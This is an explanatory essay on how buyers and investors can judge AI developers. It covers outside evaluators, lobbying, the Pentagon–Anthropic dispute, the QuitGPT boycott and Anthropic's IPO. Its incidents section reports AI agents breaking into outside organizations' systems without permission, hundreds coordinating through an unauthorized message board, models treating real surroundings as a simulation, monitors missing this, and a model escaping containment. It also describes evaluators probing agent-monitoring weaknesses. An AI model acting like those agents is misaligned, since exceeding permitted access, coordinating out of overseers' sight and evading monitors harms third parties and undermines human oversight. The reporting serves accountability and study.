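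On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November, but it gives each group only the access OpenAI considers necessary for a particular assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the pledge. He also points out that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in late September, without mentioning Altman's pledge. OpenAI could still keep the pledge by widening access after this first phase.

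### Lobbying and political spending

Some developers say they would slow down if the law made their rivals do the same. Outsiders can test this claim by looking at what those developers ask legislators for. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans and let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments that softened it, then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported it, although his company xAI has one of the weakest safety records in the published rankings. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

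Anthropic endorsed California's next AI safety bill, SB 53, in September 2025, three weeks before it became law. OpenAI had asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they followed comparable federal or European arrangements. In March 2025 it had also asked the federal government for relief from state AI laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on such laws, which the US Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 that July. OpenAI's position has since changed, and Reuters reported in September 2026 that it was pushing for mandatory national safety rules.

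Companies and their executives also spend money on elections, in the US often through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, supports candidates who want a single national AI framework instead of separate state rules. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up its own super PACs in 2025 to support state candidates who are friendly to the AI industry. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

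Supporting a law is good evidence of a developer's commitment to safety only if the developer would have to give something up under that law. SB 53 required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing, so Anthropic gave up little by endorsing it. Anthropic's $20 million donation equals about five hours of revenue at the rate it earned in the first half of 2026. SB 53's main duties apply only to the largest developers, so the law is a poor fit for opponents' accusation that Anthropic wants rules that would burden smaller competitors.

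Opposition is also ambiguous, since a company can sincerely believe that fifty different state laws would do more harm than good. Its opposition is more revealing if it also opposes a single national law with real penalties. Brockman's donations are his own, so they are weaker evidence about OpenAI than a company donation would be. Super PACs have to name their donors in public filings, but politically active non-profits often don't, so a buyer who finds nothing in the filings can't conclude that a company has spent nothing.

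### Incidents, and who reported them

During tests in 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered other organizations' computer systems without permission, according to cash.ch. Such an incident is sometimes a sign of carelessness, but a buyer learns at least as much from how the developer found out, whom it told, and who was allowed to investigate.

The cases at OpenAI and Anthropic are the best documented.

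| | When it happened | How it came to light | When the developer told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face reported a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | The earliest in April 2026 | Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR | September |

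OpenAI disclosed its part eight days after the attack ended, but it had little choice by then because Hugging Face had already made the break-in public. Anthropic published a week after it began searching, but its models had been breaking into real systems since January without anyone noticing. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) adds that Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had detected the activity. A careless company could probably have kept quiet, so Anthropic's disclosure deserves more credit than OpenAI's. OpenAI deserves some credit for it too, because its announcement prompted Anthropic to look.

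Anthropic later published a correction that made it look worse, which a careless company would have little reason to do. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to problems with the models' behaviour, partly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. After a longer study, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed from what it wrote.

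At least one disclosure came from a government body rather than a developer. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during the institute's own testing.

Counting incidents would be a simple way to compare developers, but it punishes those that look hardest. The number an outsider sees is

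reported incidents = real incidents × share the developer finds × share it discloses.

Suppose a careful developer has 5 incidents and finds and reports 80% of them, while a careless one has 20 and finds and reports 10%. The public hears of 4 incidents at the careful developer and 2 at the careless one, so the careful developer looks twice as bad even though it had a quarter as many incidents.

Anthropic's incident count also rose when it searched more thoroughly. It found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, then a fourth when it checked records that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious, though this result calls for some caution because Claude did the final stage of the search, reviewing 9.2 million records. Anthropic also found that one set of new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning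 led them to treat its surroundings as simulated.

OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to CNA's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. That number isn't comparable to Anthropic's four incidents, because the two companies searched different records and may have used different thresholds for reporting.

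Some databases of AI incidents make the problem worse. OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, records OpenAI's decision to pause a model that had not been involved in the Hugging Face attack. Anyone who ranked companies by number of entries would count this precaution against OpenAI.

None of this excuses the incidents. Anthropic admits that it largely relied on a single layer of defence in its cyber tests and generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards. A repeat of the same type of accident is especially informative because the developer has already had a chance to fix the cause. OpenAI strengthened its research systems in July and August, but a model still found a way to the outside world in September. This is stronger evidence about how difficult containment is, or how well OpenAI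 does it, than about whether the company cares about safety.

### What outside testers can confirm

Outside testers can check some of what a buyer would otherwise have to take on trust. They can measure what a model can do, try to break its safeguards, and compare a company's account with its internal records. How much they can confirm depends on what the company shows them and lets them publish.

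Tests of finished models are the most common check on developers' conduct. OpenAI had outside groups test GPT-5 for abilities such as working alone on long tasks, deceiving people and planning laboratory work. Government institutes in Britain and the US have tested Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic says their work has made its systems more secure.

Some reviews now cover models that companies use internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' unedited written reasoning. In return for this kind of access, companies usually get some control over what the reviewers publish.

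Two METR staff members and a scientist from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack and took no payment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, worked from more than a thousand complete records and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Readers can rely on these findings more than on a company statement. But the visit didn't cover earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, so it couldn't show whether the problem was solved.

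According to The Decoder, METR would want much more access for a thorough investigation, including permission to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Anthropic's agreement with METR on its four incidents comes closer to this. The agreement lasts eight weeks, can be extended, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

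In a separate pilot between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several new weaknesses, and OpenAI told them it had since repaired those that affected its working safeguards. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had not verified the repairs. The public got a summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received, and the researchers weren't allowed to say what OpenAI had removed from the public version.

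In October, Anthropic improved its terms for the outside evaluator METR, giving six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval before it can publish.

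Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators need deep access because the company can't publish safety-relevant information that would help criminals or competitors. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details could help other developers go faster.

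McCandlish's reason is plausible, because information that speeds up rivals could make the danger worse. But withholding it also protects Anthropic's commercial secrets, so an outsider can't tell which motive mattered more. METR at least told readers that the evidence was missing, which it couldn't do in its pilot at OpenAI that summer.

OpenAI's November agreements improve on the pilot. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement with another of the four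 groups, the start-up Goodfire, looks more like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Companies still choose who reviews them, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. METR reduces this pressure by raising money elsewhere, and it reported commitments of about $71 million over the six months to August 2026. Using an outside evaluator has also become weaker evidence that a developer takes safety seriously, now that the White House Accord commits the large US developers to it. Whether the evaluator can publish without approval and tell readers about redactions matters more to a buyer than whether it works in the developer's offices.

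### Safetywashing

By 2022, people worried about AI risk were using "safetywashing", modelled on "greenwashing", to describe safety work that would have happened anyway. Ren and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to measure this in *Safetywashing*. For each of many models, they combined results on general ability tests into one capability score, then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark followed that score.

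Ren and colleagues found that scores on many popular safety benchmarks rose closely with models' general ability. A company can therefore improve its "safety" score by building a more capable model, without doing any extra work on safety. Suppose every company's new models score 75 on a truthfulness test and every company's old ones scored 60. Whichever company released a model last will look safest. The improvement may be real and useful to customers, but it doesn't show that the company made any special effort. Ren and colleagues recommended that researchers build safety benchmarks whose scores don't simply rise with ability.

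Gray Swan's ranking partly avoids this problem. Different companies lead on different tests, which would be unlikely if all the tests measured general ability.

NDTV reports that companies have promoted outside evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing down. Evaluation can be valuable on those terms, but a company that decides in advance not to slow down has ruled out the most expensive response to a bad result. Buyers can look for a case where an evaluator found a serious problem and the company delayed something because of it.

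OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, and reported that the model refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help in one set of tests, up from 59% for an earlier model. If the figures are right, Astra is harder to misuse. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, and it needed better safeguards before it could sell a model with such strong hacking abilities. The results therefore reveal less about OpenAI's priorities than its decision a few weeks later to hold back the next version.

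## Rewarding a developer as a customer

In late February 2026, Anthropic refused terms that the US Department of Defense wanted for its use of Claude. OpenAI signed its own deal with the department hours later, and many people responded by deleting ChatGPT or downloading Claude. This is the best-documented case of customers choosing between AI developers on ethical grounds, although most published figures cover only the first few days.

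### What Anthropic refused

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. In July it awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and in September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Mowshowitz calls that language highly unusual in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. By Anthropic's account, summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop all its restrictions except those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can kill without a human decision.

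Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended one limit by arguing that some uses of AI could undermine democratic values, and the other by arguing that today's models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to end the contract and label the company a national security risk. On Friday 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Hegseth then announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*).

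Some people who agreed with the limits still blamed Anthropic for the dispute. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants government agencies to keep generative AI out of weapons altogether because it makes too many mistakes. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation*, she accused Amodei of causing the problem by overselling the technology.

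The refusal is reasonable evidence that Anthropic will give up money to keep a limit. The $200 million contract was only about 1% of the company's yearly revenue at the time. The label was a bigger threat, because it could stop defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. A company that cared only about sales would probably have dropped the last two restrictions as well.

### What OpenAI signed

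OpenAI said it had the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a third on high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes part of the contract, which allows "all lawful purposes" with some restrictions. One bars the system from directing autonomous weapons by itself wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This is narrower than a ban because it applies only where such a requirement exists.

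OpenAI argued that its technical safeguards made up for this. Its models would run only in the cloud, which it said would keep them out of fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI would also run its own filters and involve security-cleared staff. It claimed these protections were stronger than those in Anthropic's original contract. The argument is serious because a supplier that runs its own filters might notice a breach, whereas a written rule alone relies on the customer's honesty. But outsiders can't check how the filters work on a classified network.

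On Monday 2 March, OpenAI added language to the contract that prohibits the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by buying their personal data from commercial sources. The department also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement before they could use OpenAI's services. The additions did not change the published clause on weapons. Sam Altman wrote the same day that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed the announcement, which "just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

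The customers' protest probably contributed to this change, since OpenAI made it within three days and it addressed one of their main complaints. OpenAI said the change was meant to make its principles clear. Altman was also about to face his employees at a company-wide meeting, so he had to satisfy them as well as customers.

### What customers did

The most detailed figures come from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports the following changes in the United States.

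| Measure | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls, 28 February | Up 295% | The day before |
| ChatGPT uninstalls, daily average from 28 February to 3 March | Up 200% | The previous 30 days |
| ChatGPT downloads, 28 February | Down 13% | The day before |
| ChatGPT daily users, 1 March | Down 2% | The previous week |
| Claude downloads, 27 February | Up 37% | The day before |
| Claude downloads, 28 February | Up 51% | The day before |

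A rise of 295% means almost four times as many people deleted the app as on the previous day. The average daily change over the previous 30 days had been 9%. But Sensor Tower published no count of uninstalls, so the total may still have been small. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription.

Claude's downloads slightly more than doubled over the two days (1.37 × 1.51 ≈ 2.07). Claude took first place in Apple's US App Store on Saturday 28 February and was still there three days later, with ChatGPT second. The download estimates are only approximate. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports that Appfigures put Saturday's increase in Claude's downloads at 88%, compared with Sensor Tower's 51%.

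App charts rank apps by new downloads, which are a poor measure of how many people use each app. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times larger than Claude's. Claude's daily users grew by 10% worldwide on 2 March, but even if all of those additional users had left ChatGPT, it would have lost only about a sixth of 1% of its audience. ChatGPT's daily users rose by 3% worldwide on the same day.

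ChatGPT's US website visits suggest a larger effect. They were 17% lower on Sunday 1 March than a week earlier, but Lee gives the comparison date as 23 February, a Monday, so some of the fall may be the usual difference between a weekend and a working day.

### Other reasons for Claude's rise

Claude was becoming more popular before the dispute reached the news. It ranked 124th in the App Store on 28 January. Anthropic then ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, and Claude entered the top ten for the first time on 13 February, according to 9to5Mac. Anthropic had also launched several popular products and a feature for importing a user's stored memories into Claude.

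The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude sees record subscriber growth* reports that Claude's paid subscribers more than doubled in 2026, based on card payments from about 28 million US consumers. The increase was especially large between January and February, so much of it came before 27 February. The article attributes the growth to product launches and cultural moments as well as the dispute.

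Those earlier causes can't easily explain why uninstalls of ChatGPT jumped the day after OpenAI's deal. The dispute almost certainly caused most of that jump. It is less clear why Claude's downloads rose, because many people first learned that Claude existed from the news coverage of Anthropic's refusal. Some new users will have approved of the company's stand, and others will have been curious about an app the president had just attacked. Downloads of Google's Gemini rose too, by 9%, although Google had no part in the dispute.

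Anthropic's revenue is a poor measure of the boycott. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that the company's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had risen from roughly $14 billion to over $19 billion in a few weeks. Adding $5 billion a year through $20 monthly subscriptions would take about 21 million new subscribers. The article appeared four days after the Pentagon dispute came to a head, and it attributes the growth to strong adoption of Anthropic's models and products.

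### How long the shift lasted

Sensor Tower's figures end on 3 March, when uninstalls of ChatGPT were still rising. The figures don't track individual users, so they can't show how many people later reinstalled the app. Claude's place at the top of the App Store was temporary. The New Republic notes that Meta's Muse agent reached first place within days of its launch in September.

Later estimates still put ChatGPT far ahead of Claude. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 36.6% of US internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, compared with 27.4% for Gemini and 5.4% for Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Anthropic's revenue kept growing, but more slowly by the third quarter, when it rose 45% in three months to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to stronger competing models and customers' dislike of some of Claude's new versions.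 If he is right, customers still cared about quality despite any goodwill Anthropic earned in March.

The legal dispute has lasted much longer than the surge in downloads. The Pentagon based its designation of Anthropic on two laws. In August, a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one of them, ruling that the department had violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by 2 votes to 1. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but decided that only its actions mattered.

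The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the ruling doesn't apply to the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant the request.

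### How big the boycott was

A campaign called QuitGPT is behind much of the protest. It began before the Pentagon deal, after records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a super PAC supporting Trump (TechRadar, *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*). In early March the campaign claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action. That count included people who had cancelled a subscription, shared a boycott message or signed up on the campaign's website (Farrant 2026, *Cancel ChatGPT*). No outside organization has verified the number.

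Many of those people had probably joined before OpenAI signed the deal. The campaign's counter seems to have stood at 1.2 million by about 27 February, the day of the deal, which leaves about 300,000 people who could have joined in response to it. A commenter in *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, also noticed that the counter seemed to include anyone who ticked any of several boxes, only one of which said that they had cancelled.

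QuitGPT's claim later grew to 2.5 million and then four million. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* reports that the four million figure is based on website signatures, social media shares and app usage data. Adding those together can count the same person several times.

If all 1.5 million people in the early claim had cancelled a $20 monthly plan, OpenAI would have lost $360 million a year (1.5 million × $20 × 12). That is the largest direct loss consistent with the claim, and it is less than 2% of the company's annualized revenue, which was over $20 billion at the end of 2025.

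The real loss was almost certainly smaller, because the calculation assumes that everyone on the counter was a paying subscriber who cancelled. ChatGPT had about 50 million subscribers and 900 million weekly users in late February, so only about 5.6% of its users paid. The table shows how the estimated loss changes depending on who cancelled.

| Who cancelled a $20 plan | Subscribers lost | Revenue lost in a year | Share of $20 billion |
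|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the counter | 1,500,000 | $360 million | 1.8% |
| Everyone who joined after about 27 February | 300,000 | $72 million | 0.36% |
| 5.6% of everyone on the counter | 83,000 | $20 million | 0.1% |

The last row could be too low, because people who join a boycott may be more likely than the average user to have a paid plan, and some will have had more expensive plans. But some would have cancelled anyway, and others will have come back before the year was over, so it could also be too high.

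The calculation covers only subscription revenue. When a customer leaves, OpenAI also spends less on computing power, so its profit falls by less than its revenue. Losing a free user could raise or lower profit, because free users cost money to serve but also see advertisements. The forum commenter asked whether giving up the free version would hurt OpenAI at all, since investors might lose confidence but the company's bills would fall.

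The boycott may also have made it harder for OpenAI to recruit, or led people to recommend a different chatbot at work. These effects could have hurt the company more than the lost subscriptions, but the published figures don't measure them.

About 8.3 million people, or roughly one subscriber in six, would have had to cancel a $20-a-month plan and stay away for a year to cost OpenAI a tenth of that $20 billion through subscriptions alone.

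### What customers rewarded

OpenAI could at least easily tell what the protest was about. The day after the deal, uninstalls of ChatGPT jumped and one-star reviews rose by 775%, so managers were unlikely to blame a price change or a slow server.

However, the people who switched were rewarding Anthropic for limits on using its models for surveillance and weapons, which are different from care about catastrophic risk. The two overlap a little, since an unreliable model in control of weapons could kill many people, and mass surveillance could help a government or company seize power. But a developer can refuse both uses and still do a poor job of testing whether its models can help people make biological weapons, or of protecting the models from theft.

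The timing shows how separate the two subjects can be. On 24 February, three days before OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, Anthropic ended its pledge to pause development. This gave people who cared mainly about catastrophic risk a new reason to trust Anthropic less, yet Claude rose to first place in the App Store. Most of the people downloading it had probably never heard of the pledge.

QuitGPT's advice also had little to do with safety rankings. It recommended Claude, but also Gemini and several smaller services that it considered private or open-source. It warned against Grok, whose developer does have one of the lowest grades on the AI Safety Index. A former ChatGPT subscriber who followed this advice might have moved to Google, which the Index graded slightly below OpenAI.

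A customer who wants to reward work on catastrophic risk can still learn from the protest, which had a clear event to respond to, a simple complaint and an easy alternative. A developer dropping a testing commitment or releasing a model without a system card is also a clear event, and customers can respond the same week by cancelling and giving that as their reason. Persuading millions of people to join them will be harder, because testing commitments are less familiar than autonomous weapons.

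### Whether people would pay more for safer AI

Switching in March cost people very little, because both companies have free versions and charge about $20 a month for a standard paid plan. The surge therefore shows that some people will choose a developer on ethical grounds when the price is the same, but it doesn't show how much extra they would pay.

Researchers often measure this with a choice experiment. Participants choose repeatedly between products that differ in price and in several features, and the researchers estimate how much each feature and each extra dollar affects the choice. If *β* is how much a feature adds to a product's appeal and *α* is how much appeal it loses for each extra dollar, then

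willingness to pay = *β* / *α*.

If a safety feature raises the chance that people choose an assistant by as much as a $3 price cut does, they value the feature at $3.

*Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* (König, Wurster and Siewert, 2022) reports an experiment of this type on personal AI assistants, with more than 1,000 people in Germany. Participants valued assistants that could explain how they worked, but a small price increase cancelled out that advantage. They hardly cared how much energy an assistant used. Energy use is more comparable to catastrophic risk than explainability is, because in both cases most of the harm falls on people other than the user.

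In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people and found that a label showing that an AI system had passed an audit increased their trust in it and their willingness to use it. The effect was stronger when the system made high-stakes decisions. But the participants were not spending their own money, and their answers did not commit them to using anything.

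Economists have roughly estimated how much people exaggerate in such surveys. Murphy and colleagues (2005) compared hypothetical and real payments in 28 studies and found that the typical hypothetical amount was 1.35 times the real one, though the gap was much larger in some studies. At the typical ratio, people who say they would pay $4 more a month for a safer chatbot would actually pay about $3.

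Experiments with real choices give mixed results. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) reports an experiment with coffee labels in 26 stores of a US grocery chain. A Fair Trade label raised sales of the two most popular coffees by almost 10% compared with a meaningless label. When the stores raised prices, buyers of the more expensive coffee kept buying it, but a 9% increase cut sales of the cheaper one by 30%. Some customers will pay more to benefit strangers, but many will choose a product that does so only if it costs no more.

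*The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) is less encouraging. Researchers at MIT asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some of the students a free pizza to share. The offer made students much more willing to give real addresses, including those who had said they cared about privacy. The loss of privacy fell on their friends, much as the harm from a careless AI developer would fall mostly on people who never chose its product.

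None of these experiments asked people to pay for a lower chance of catastrophe, so they are only indirect evidence of how much extra a careful developer could charge. They suggest that most subscribers would pay little extra, and that a careful developer will attract far more of them if its product is also as good and as cheap as the alternatives.

### Why businesses choose a model

Anthropic gets more than 80% of its revenue from businesses, according to MediaPost. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that over 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. About 250 of them brought in at least $10 million each. A customer that pays $10 million a year brings in as much revenue as about 42,000 people on a $20-a-month plan. Someone who helps choose AI software at work may therefore have far more influence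 through that choice than through a personal subscription.

The two decisions are also connected. The New Republic quotes Anthropic's prospectus as calling individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because people who like Claude at home push for it at work. A personal subscription can therefore be worth more to a developer than its price, but only if the subscriber recommends the product.

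Amodei has argued that safety and commercial success go together. In Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he claims that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. A survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, offers some support. It asked 600 people who buy technology for US companies why they moved to a new model. Security and safety was the most common reason at 46%, followed by price at 44% and performance at 42%.

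But Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and the differences between those answers are small. The survey also combined security and safety in one answer, so a bank worried about leaking customers' records would choose it even if the bank had never thought about biological weapons.

Menlo's *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, based on a survey of about 150 technical leaders, gives more weight to performance. Only 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Usage data from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers choose between many companies' models, also suggests that safety is rarely decisive. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that the most used model on OpenRouter in February 2026 came from MiniMax, a Chinese company that the AI Safety Index doesn't grade.

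Amodei's claim also depends on who controls the model. Businesses want software that follows their instructions, and they will pay for a model that doesn't delete files or make up invoices. They have less reason to pay for limits that the developer imposes on them. The Pentagon, an extreme example, objected to such limits. The appeals court accepted that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered necessary.

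Anthropic is less confident in its prospectus than Amodei is that safety pays. According to The New Republic, the company warns investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Businesses are therefore likely to reward the safety work that makes a product dependable, but someone else will have to pay for the work that protects the rest of the public.

### What a buyer can write into a contract

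Unlike an ordinary subscriber, a large business customer can ask for specific promises in its contract. OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon shows that developers will negotiate such terms and even revise them after signing. The deal's weapons clause also shows why exact wording matters.

A buyer who cares about catastrophic risk could ask the developer to:

- give notice before it weakens its safety framework, and let the customer leave without a penalty if it does;
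- publish a system card before it moves the customer to a new model, and keep the old model available for a few months;
- report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, including incidents that did not affect the customer;
- share the findings of outside evaluators, with a list of anything the developer removed.

The right to leave is probably the most valuable of these, because it makes a voluntary promise more expensive to break. Suppose a developer would lose $2 billion by pausing but could avoid the pause by rewriting its framework. A careless developer will do so if no customers would leave over the change. Now suppose 250 customers who each spend $10 million a year have this right in their contracts. If all of them would leave for a year, rewriting the framework would cost the developer $2.5 billion in revenue, so pausing would be cheaper. If only half would leave, the developer would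 lose $1.25 billion and still have a reason to rewrite the framework.

The clause therefore works only if customers could realistically switch to another supplier. A company can prepare for this by testing its main tasks on two developers' models and keeping its software compatible with both. This takes some staff time, but it also helps protect the company against price rises and outages, so a manager can justify it without mentioning safety.

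Small companies usually have to accept a developer's standard terms. But most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, and these customers can often move some of their work to another developer without renegotiating. A company that does this for safety reasons should tell its account manager in writing which of the original developer's decisions prompted the move, and what that developer would have to do to win the work back.

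## Rewarding a developer with investment

A customer who pays $20 for a month of Claude is paying Anthropic, but someone who buys $10,000 of Anthropic shares on the stock exchange is usually paying the investor who sold them. Investors can still help a developer, but how much they help depends on when they buy and how many others do the same.

### How a share purchase reaches a company

A company raises money from shares only when it sells new ones, in the primary market. Investors then trade those shares with each other in the secondary market. Their trades affect the company only through the share price.

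A higher price lowers the cost of capital, the return that investors require before they fund a company. To raise another $10 billion, Anthropic would have to issue about 120 million shares at $83, the price at which it listed, but only 79 million at $126, where the shares closed on 4 December. At the higher price, existing owners give up less of the company for the same money. Staff pay works the same way. An engineer with a $1 million share award gets about 12,000 shares at $83 and 7,900 at $126, so a high price makes it cheaper to hire people. (It can also make the people already there rich enough to leave.)

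Managers also use the cost of capital to choose projects. A $1 billion data centre that earns $85 million a year is worth building if investors require a return of 8%, but not if they require 9%. A lower cost of capital makes all kinds of projects more attractive, and the company doesn't have to spend the money on safety. Investors who worry about a race between developers may not want to fund the data centre.

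### What buyers gave Anthropic in November

When Anthropic listed on 19 November, it and its founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81.3 billion. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that the company had marketed the shares at $70 to $78, and that investors ordered nearly seven times the number available. About 956 million of the shares were new. The seven co-founders sold the other 23.6 million and kept the proceeds, about $2 billion.

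The final total was larger because the banks running the sale used an option to buy another 147 million new shares. Anthropic (2026) reports that the company itself received $91.6 billion from the public offering, before fees. It received another $26.0 billion from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies, which bought shares privately at the same price.

A saver with $10,000 to invest in the offering could buy 120 shares for $9,960. If that saver had stayed away, the banks would have sold those shares to another investor whose order they had cut, and Anthropic would have received the same amount.

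Total demand did affect how much Anthropic raised. The middle of the marketed range was $74, so Anthropic got $9 more per share than it might have expected. On 956 million new shares, that is $8.6 billion, about 24 times the largest direct loss the QuitGPT boycott could have caused OpenAI in a year. Anthropic also sold about 155 million more shares than it first marketed, which brought in another $12.9 billion but spread ownership more thinly.

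Each buyer's part in this was small. Orders reportedly totaled close to $500 billion. If every dollar ordered gets equal credit for the extra $8.6 billion, a $10,000 order accounts for about $170. This estimate is rough because Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*, warns that the orders were non-binding and padded. Investors who expect to receive a fraction of what they ask for tend to ask for more than they want. If only half of the total was real demand, a real $10,000 order accounts for about $340.

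Nobody has published how many of the orders came from people who care about safety. If a tenth of them did, and all of those people had stayed away, the banks would still have had more than six orders for every share. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) quotes an analyst who thought some buyers didn't want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company.

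### The share price since the listing

The shares have moved a long way since the offering.

| Date | Price |
|---|---|
| 18 November, offering price | $83.00 |
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 |
| 24 November, mid-morning | $77.90 |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 |
| 4 December, close | $126.00 |

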